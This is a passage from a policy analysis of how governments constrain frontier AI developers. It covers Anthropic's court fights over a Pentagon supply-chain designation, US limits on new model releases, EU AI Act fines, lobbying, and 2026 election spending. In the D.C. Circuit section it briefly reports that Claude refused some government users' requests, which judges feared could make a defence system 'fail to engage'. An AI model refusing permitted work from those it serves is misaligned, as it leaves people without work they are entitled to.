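Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each of the two laws sends challenges to a different court. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, so the order to shun Anthropic was in force for only about four weeks. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

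Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had claimed in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach the model once the Pentagon has a copy. According to Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

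On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law in the California case.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Section 4713 of title 41, from the 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
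| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add harmful functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add harmful functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |
| What it means in practice | The government may not enforce this designation, the ban on unrelated business or Trump's order to the agencies | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done under its contracts |

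Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the supplier's motive does not matter under this reading. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well. They relied on past cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

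The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California result, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An aircraft maker, for example, can use Claude to design airliners or run its payroll, but not for work on a fighter jet contract to which a Pentagon contracting officer has applied the exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors don't have to remove Claude until an officer tells them to in writing.

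The surviving designation may also cover some work that the blocked one did not. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department conceded in the California case that the blocked designation would not stop contractors from using an ordinary Claude licence to write software for the Pentagon. Under the 2018 act, the exclusion can cover any use of Claude to perform a contract.

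The two courts are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin also stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model the military already has, whereas the Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains the next one. Both points are correct, but the second is a weaker reason for urgency because the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

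The broad reading of "manipulate" covers every leading developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The government must still find a risk to national security and show that no milder measure would work, but the majority largely deferred to the Pentagon on both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to guard against foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly limits its product. A contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the label.

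### Who gave way

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover almost any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

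Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company says the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, but investors who knew about it still valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. The next day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

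Neither side has given way. Anthropic kept the two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed from Claude, but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The government has shown that it can exclude a leading developer from military work, but it has not shown that it can force one to supply a product on the government's terms, because Hegseth never used the law he had threatened to invoke for that purpose.

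The government depended on Anthropic but also had alternatives, and both facts affected the outcome. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Other agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. But Hegseth could exclude the company because other developers would accept his terms. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, he would have had to either concede or try to compel it.

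Anthropic owed its survival on these terms more to the courts than to its market power. A much smaller company with the same evidence could have won the California case, though it might have run out of customers or money first. This complicates the view that firms are outgrowing states, because it was the law that limited what the government could do. A government facing weaker courts, as in China, would have had fewer limits. Winning in California was not enough because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, Anthropic had to defeat both designations, while the government needed only one to survive.

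This dispute is weak evidence about safety regulation. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and it wanted fewer safeguards. A regulator that wanted more safeguards would rely on different laws and might face a different response from the company.

### The June order and the limits on new models

The US government had more success in June 2026, when it wanted companies to hold back new models. Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI that set up a voluntary, classified testing programme for frontier models. Later that month the administration ended public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. At the government's request, OpenAI then appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

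Ball described these events in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* and concluded that voluntary testing had in practice become compulsory licensing. He is well informed, having worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and helped write its AI Action Plan, but he also has interests in the matter. He supported Anthropic as a friend of the court in the Washington case, and his essay carries a notice that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests a tie to a company whose model the policy was delaying.

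The limits on GPT-5.6 worked like a licence, since OpenAI held back a wide release at the government's request. Fable 5 was already public, so its withdrawal was closer to a product recall. Both cases support Ball's main point that the government was deciding which models the public could use under a programme it called voluntary.

The word "licensing" may even make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A company applying for a licence can normally find out what it has to prove, how long the decision will take and where it can appeal. According to Ball, nobody knew the requirements in this case, including the administration. The government had hired an experienced director for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of that period.

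Ball was too pessimistic in expecting the government to block every public release until it had a safety standard. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to the public, and Anthropic released an updated Fable in September. The government controlled the timing of these releases but did not keep the models off the market permanently.

Ball takes the government's fears seriously because he thinks frontier models carry a real risk of catastrophe, and he blames officials and allies of the administration for playing it down for a year. But he objects to how the government acted. He argues that developers learn how well their safeguards work only when large numbers of people use a model, and that restricting the best models to a few powerful organisations is itself dangerous. Cotra has a similar worry about a company keeping its best model to itself, but here the government would choose who gets access.

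He also argues that delays are expensive, because a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $100 million a week for 20 weeks, until rivals match it. If the government delays only this developer by four weeks, the developer has 16 weeks left and loses $400 million. If the government delays every developer by four weeks, rivals also catch up four weeks later and most of the loss disappears, unless the rival is a foreign company outside the government's reach. A common rule is therefore much cheaper for each company than separate requests.

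The threat behind these requests is less clear than Hegseth's was. A voluntary programme cannot punish a company for staying out. But three months earlier, the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, so a developer that received a request in June had reason to worry about refusing. Ball writes that the experience was making the industry want clear rules, much as cryptocurrency companies did after the Biden administration's campaign against them.

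The companies quickly gave way in this confrontation, which supports the view that a home state can control its developers when it wants to, even without a new statute. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had strongly disagreed, since a firm may obey more readily when it is told to be more careful rather than less. Anthropic had long warned about dangerous models and may have shared some of the government's concern, whereas in February the Pentagon had asked the company to abandon limits it considered essential.

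### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Union has the most detailed legal powers over leading AI firms. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

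Every developer covered by these rules must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

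Enforcement would normally go through several steps:

1. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
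4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, denies access or ignores a required measure. The developer can respond before the Commission decides, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers would settle some disputes that the Americans have handled by improvising. A company can know in advance what the Commission may ask of it and where to appeal. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, so officials have someone to hold to account.

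By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. Its other digital cases have taken much longer. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, under a law on online services, and fined the company €120 million two years later. It took 13 months to fine Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its law on large digital platforms. Fining an AI developer by December would therefore have been unusually quick, even if the Commission had been determined to do so at the first opportunity.

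The fine on X also showed that a host state may face pressure from a firm's home government. American officials denounced the fine, and later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the law, from entering the country. A developer backed by its home government has less need to defy Europe itself.

A firm can decline to join a voluntary scheme without defying the government. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the code of practice that the Commission offers developers as a way to demonstrate compliance. The law still binds Meta, which must show that it complies in another way. The Commission's power to make a firm obey would be tested if the firm refused an information request or kept a banned model on sale.

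### What a fine is worth

The Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For any company with annual sales of €500 million or more, the maximum fine equals about 11 days' sales. For smaller companies, the €15 million maximum is a larger share of sales. A company with sales of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of them, or about 55 days' worth.

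A company deciding whether to break a rule also has to consider how likely it is to pay. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the Commission imposes it. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. At a 30 percent chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is:

0.30 × €600 million = €180 million

If a company has a 30 percent chance of being fined for a violation, and the fine is the maximum 3 percent of yearly sales, the expected penalty is 0.9 percent of those sales, or about 3.3 days' worth. The 30 percent is an assumption, and the real chance depends partly on how soon anyone outside the company discovers the violation. The expected penalty would be smaller if the Commission usually set fines well below the maximum.

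Whether this is enough to make a company obey depends on what it would gain by disobeying. Suppose a company could release a model three weeks early by skipping a required test, and the model raises its sales by a fifth. The extra sales are worth 21 × 0.2 = 4.2 days of normal sales. If half of that is left after the cost of running the model, the company gains 2.1 days' sales. This is less than the expected penalty of 3.3 days' sales, so the company has a reason to run the test. If the chance of enforcement were only 15 percent, the expected penalty would fall to about 1.6 days' sales, and skipping the test would be profitable.

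Raising the chance of enforcement can therefore deter a company as much as raising the fine. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and its managers' own wish to follow the law, all of which favour compliance. It also leaves out the value of reaching a dominant position first, which could make a few weeks worth far more than the sales they bring in.

Losing the European market would hurt the company much more than a fine would. The table assumes that Europe accounts for a quarter of the company's sales and, for comparison, that a small country accounts for 2 percent.

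| Outcome | Share of yearly sales | Days' sales | Amount for a company with sales of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, certain | 3% | 11 | €600 million |
| Maximum fine, 30% chance | 0.9% | 3.3 | €180 million |
| A year's exclusion from the EU | 25% | 91 | €5 billion |
| A year's exclusion from the small country | 2% | 7.3 | €400 million |

On average, a 4 percent chance of being excluded from the EU for a year would cost the company more in lost sales than it would pay under a 30 percent chance of the maximum fine. Its profit would fall by less than its sales, because it would save the cost of serving its European customers. If it keeps half of each sale after those costs, exclusion would still cost it about four times the maximum fine.

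The Commission would probably withdraw one model at a time instead of banning a whole company. If the newest model brought in a third of European sales, losing it for a year would cost the developer about 30 days' sales, nearly three times the maximum fine. But a withdrawal would also take the model away from European businesses that rely on it, whereas only the developer pays a fine. Companies know that this will probably make the Commission order withdrawals less often.

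A fine based on worldwide sales works best in a large market. The maximum fine would be 12 percent of the company's European sales, so the company would almost certainly pay and stay. If the small country copied the law, the same fine would be one and a half times the company's annual sales there, and the company might prefer to leave without paying.

### Italy, Australia and the limits of a host state

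Italy has already tested whether a single host state can make OpenAI change its product. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered the company to temporarily stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority cited a data leak, the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. Under EU law, it could fine OpenAI up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

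OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day or so of the data protection authority's order. The authority then listed changes for the company to make by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, with more information about its use of personal data, a form for objecting to training and a step in which users confirmed their age. It had met most of the immediate demands, but Italy had not settled whether the original training was lawful.

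Italy had more leverage than its own market gave it, because it was enforcing a law that applies throughout the EU. Two weeks after Italy's order, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint group on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to consider that other authorities might issue similar orders. The changes were also easy to make. OpenAI could add a form and an age question in a few weeks, but it might have left Italy if told to retrain the model without Italians' data.

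Australia's inquiry into OpenAI is an example of a host state acting outside such a bloc. A company can usually answer an inquiry without changing its product. OpenAI would have more reason to refuse if the inquiry led to an order that cost it money. If Australia provided 2 percent of the company's sales, leaving for a year would lose OpenAI about a week of sales. It would also have to worry that larger countries might copy a successful Australian rule.

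Australia's earlier dispute with Google and Facebook over payments for news ended in a bargain, which may be the most realistic result for a country of its size. Australia could strengthen its position by acting with other host states, as Italy did through EU law.

### The confrontation that has not happened

None of these disputes involved a developer openly refusing to obey a binding safety law in its home country. The United States had no such federal law in 2026. In June the government got what it wanted through requests, and the Pentagon's dispute was over a contract. Most of the evidence also comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had publicly called for some regulation. A company controlled by a founder who rejects regulation might behave differently.

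Public disputes are a poor sample of how often firms obey. Suppose a government makes 20 demands, and the company quietly accepts 18, fights the other two in public and wins one. Newspaper readers would see the government win half the time, although the company obeyed 19 of the 20 demands. But suppose officials had also wanted 20 stricter rules and dropped them because they expected the company to win. Then the government got 19 of the 40 things it wanted, and nobody outside the discussions would know about the 20 rules it dropped.

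## Do the firms write their own rules?

Firms can also influence rules before governments adopt them. Disclosure records list who lobbied legislators and paid for their campaigns, and successive drafts of a bill show what changed.

### Lobbying in Washington

Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports on whom they work for and which subjects they raise. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the reports filed with the House for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres.

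| Who mentioned these subjects | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Pairs of one lobbyist and one client | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |

In 2025, 26 percent of all lobbyists registered in Washington lobbied on AI. When each lobbyist is counted once for every organization they represented, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the total. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

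This method counts a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as a lobbyist who works only on AI. It also misses anyone who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found only 774 organisations lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Public Citizen's wider search terms probably explain much of the gap. The trend is more certain than the totals, because both groups date the sharp rise to 2023.

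The leading developers spend little on lobbying for companies of their size. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, slightly more than those three combined (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the three companies' total at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than in the same quarter of 2025, whereas the figures above add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but do not clearly explain why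 POGO's total is higher.

Estimates for the whole field are larger. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at $130 million. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) puts it at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. Lobbyists report one sum for all the subjects they raised for a client, so any figure for AI alone depends on how the analyst divides that sum.

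Tanglis and O'Grady believe the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their counts cannot establish that. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense does not show that anyone changed a decision, and that listing a bill does not show which side the company took. Congress also usually passes only about 2 percent of all bills. By one count that POGO cites, members had introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, so two AI laws would be a normal result.

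In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, says the industry lost badly when it asked Congress to stop states from regulating it. But she thinks its lobbying is why the federal government relies on soft signals instead of enforceable rules.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the industry's political money went into elections. AI developers, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Two rival networks did most of the spending. The totals and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm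 Fight*.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other supporters of AI safety | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

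Elon Musk spent over $445 million, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. He controls xAI, so a count limited to AI committees leaves out the largest political donor among AI firm owners. About half of his money supported Republicans in Texas, which suggests his aims went well beyond AI law.

The two networks fought hardest in New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts total spending by AI committees at more than $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39 with most votes counted, and CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026)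 projected Lasher's win.

The candidate with more AI money behind him lost, though many people took the result as a victory for the industry. Lasher was the favourite from the start. The district's long-serving representative and Governor Kathy Hochul supported him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him. Transformer adds that the attacks may have made Bores better known. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company.

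The campaign against Bores could still have influenced other legislators. Transformer compares it with the work of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent over $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. He lost his seat. A legislator who sees that may avoid the subject, which gives the committee what it wants without any spending on that legislator's race. But that deterrent weakened in 2026, when Brown won Ohio's other seat even though the industry spent more than $64 million against him, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The attack on Bores also cost Leading the Future a donation. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give as much again, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected.

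Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Both AI networks had largely stayed out of the general election (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The main exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related committee spent $4.8 million there on Senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

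White counted twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. The side that crypto or AI money favoured lost nine of them. The committees spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, but over $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, so the total is poor evidence about AI money.

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins looks much better mainly because it chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose that, without its help, 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning and the other eight had a 50 percent chance. They would still have won 38 + 4 = 42 seats on average. Public First won a smaller share of its races, perhaps only because it chose harder ones.

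The winners also do not always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the committee's donors oppose. Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two best-known AI safety bills, win a seat in the House. He had been writing such bills for years, so the donors clearly backed a man who already agreed with them.

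### How two California bills changed

A company's influence is easier to trace in legislative drafts, because its requests and the new wording are both dated. In February 2024 Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic sent him a list of changes that would win its support, and in August a committee of the state assembly adopted several of them. His second bill, SB 53, followed in 2025. The table also includes New York's RAISE Act, which changed after the legislature passed it.

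| Bill | Earlier version | Later version | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The attorney general could seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm occurred | Penalties only after harm or when a danger was imminent | Anthropic |
| SB 1047 | A new state agency would oversee frontier models | No new agency | Anthropic |
| SB 53 | Large developers would need yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits | Technology companies had opposed such audits in general |
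| SB 53 | Developers would report incidents under state rules only | A developer may follow a federal standard instead if the state recognises it | OpenAI, which had wanted more |
| RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million and $3 million | Governor Hochul, after opposition from the industry |
| RAISE Act | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | Governor Hochul, after opposition from the industry |

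Anthropic clearly influenced SB 1047. The company asked for particular changes, legislators made them within weeks, and Wiener publicly credited the company. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it, and OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

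The veto is harder to trace to a firm. The bill's opponents wanted it, but they may not have caused it. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That was not the companies' main complaint, and a governor who wanted only to please them would hardly have suggested covering more models. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill, and Musk had supported it.

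SB 53 was less demanding from the start, since an expert panel Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended transparency. In August 2025 OpenAI asked him to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or an agreement with federal testers. The final law includes a much narrower version that covers only incident reports. Legislators removed the audits in early September, Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it that month. The sequence is consistent with a bargain with the industry, but it does not show who had the audits removed.

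The lower fines in New York may matter less than they seem. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, a $10 million fine is about four and a half hours of sales and a $1 million fine is 26 minutes, so neither would deter it much. Dropping the ban on unreasonably risky releases was the larger concession, because the ban would have let the state object to a model itself and not only to missing paperwork.

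### The campaign against state laws

Firms that lose fights over state legislation can ask the federal government to override the states. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Federal preemption of state laws became one of the main subjects of AI lobbying that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Anthropic opposed the ban on enforcement, and Amodei argued against it publicly.

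On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence bill failed in December. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

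An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois went on to pass its own law. The order could still discourage states that depend on the broadband money or do not want to pay for a lawsuit. The campaign then returned to Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on the subjects it covers.

The 99–1 vote is strong evidence that the industry did not control Congress, at least on this question. But the campaign for preemption was an unusually hard test of the industry's influence, because the firms needed Congress to act, when they usually need it to do nothing. As NDTV Profit explains, a federal law has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, so a determined opponent has several chances to stop it.

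Suppose a bill has an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of these three stages. Its chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. An opponent who cuts the chance at one stage to 30 percent halves this to 11 percent, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to 36 percent. The same access is therefore more useful to a firm that wants to block a rule than to one that wants to pass it. This puts OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage when they ask for federal limits, and it helps any company that quietly prefers none.

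### What researchers have found about capture

Few studies have tried to measure regulatory capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly worried that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none, or with rules that favour some goals over others.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
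|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| The status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviews help identify where to look for capture, but they do not show how often it happens, because 17 informed people may share a suspicion without having seen it confirmed. If the experts are right about agenda-setting, though, lobbying records miss the most important channel of influence, because a firm that persuades officials to worry about one danger does not have to lobby against a rule on another.

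Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 and found that 84 were with companies or trade associations. This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of regulatory capture, since the EU adopted binding duties for general-purpose models the following year over the objections of several developers. Officials writing technical rules also have an innocent reason to meet the companies that build the systems.

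Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. One of their explanations is that existing policy already reflects the influence of those who were powerful in the past, so they mostly need to defend it. There was little existing AI policy to defend, but developers can also defend the absence of rules.

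### When growth becomes the argument

Firms can exert structural power without lobbying, so it would not appear in any of these records. One sign of it is how much economic growth depends on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth.

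The figure exaggerates how much the economy depended on AI. It includes equipment and software unrelated to AI, and it does not subtract imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on foreign-made equipment, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP by only $40 billion. Some of the money and workers would also have gone to other uses if nobody had built data centres.

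Share prices depend on AI too. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75 percent of the S&P 500 index's returns since the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae. If Nvidia's shares fell by a fifth, their owners would lose $1.2 trillion. Economists often assume that people cut their spending by a few cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, the cut would be $36 billion a year, roughly a tenth of a percent of US GDP. A fall across all AI-related shares would reduce spending by several times as much, and many voters have pensions invested in those shares.

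Officials have used this argument. In November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption for the second time, Trump wrote that overregulation by the states threatened AI investment, which he called an engine of growth. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and warned that a reversal could bring a recession. Newsom made a milder version of the argument when he referred to California's 32 leading companies.

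These statements show that officials found the argument useful in public, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because Trump and Sacks had opposed most AI regulation before those growth figures existed. Economic dependence also gives a government a real reason to hesitate before slowing AI development, but hardly any reason to refuse audits or incident reports. An audit that costs a developer $20 million a year will not stop it from spending billions on data centres. A cap on training or a long wait between models might, since investors fund data centres in the hope of better models.

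### Telling influence from agreement

A donor who supports like-minded candidates will seem influential even if the money changes nothing. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators already favour light rules, and a donor who wants light rules supports 50 of them and 10 of the other 40. If the money changes no votes, 50 of the 60 legislators the donor supports (83 percent) will still vote for light rules, compared with 10 of the 40 it does not support (25 percent), a gap of 58 points.

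If the money then persuades half of the 10 legislators who had disagreed, the 83 percent rises to 92 percent. That increase is a small part of the difference a reporter would find by comparing donations with votes. To detect it, researchers would have to know what those 10 legislators thought before they received the money.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran an experiment with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting and told only some of them, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would meet donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, prior agreement between donors and legislators cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that donors get better access, but it did not test whether access changes votes, and it did not involve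 AI.

The best available evidence that firms shape AI law is a change that follows their specific request, especially when the official had held a different position and other groups were asking for the opposite. SB 1047's amendments meet most of this standard. The December 2025 order meets less of it, because Trump was already hostile to regulation. Campaign spending in 2026 meets almost none of it so far, because the new Congress has not yet voted on anything. A better test will come when the legislators the two networks supported vote on preemption, particularly those who had no record on AI before they took office.

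The split between the networks makes it harder for either to get its way and gives legislators a second source of technical advice. But the two networks do not represent everybody. Both promote AI and rely largely on money from the technology industry. They disagree about safety rules and state laws, but neither campaigns to break up the largest companies or put them under public ownership. A legislator who hears only from them could weigh both sides fairly and still never consider a remedy that both would dislike.

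The requests for binding rules in November 2026 raise the same difficulty. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, a company might have written its own law, or it might have reached the same conclusion as independent experts. The details of the law would help to show which. Legislators would look captured if they copied a company's definitions and exemptions against the advice of outsiders, but not if they took up the idea and made it stricter than the company wanted. Comparing what a company tells the public with what its lobbyists request in private would also help, but American disclosure law requires lobbyists only to name the subject.

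## Can outsiders check what happens inside the firms?

Most of what a regulator would need to know about a frontier model stays inside the company that trains it, whereas lobbyists have to file public reports.

| What a regulator needs to see | What depends on it | Who had it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs: when they start, how large they are and what they teach a model to do | Any limit that applies before a model is finished | The developer, and in part the cloud company that rents it the chips |
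| Internal deployment | Any rule about models that are not on sale | The developer and a few outsiders it has invited |
| Test results, including unpublished ones | The decision to release a model | The developer and testers who have promised secrecy |
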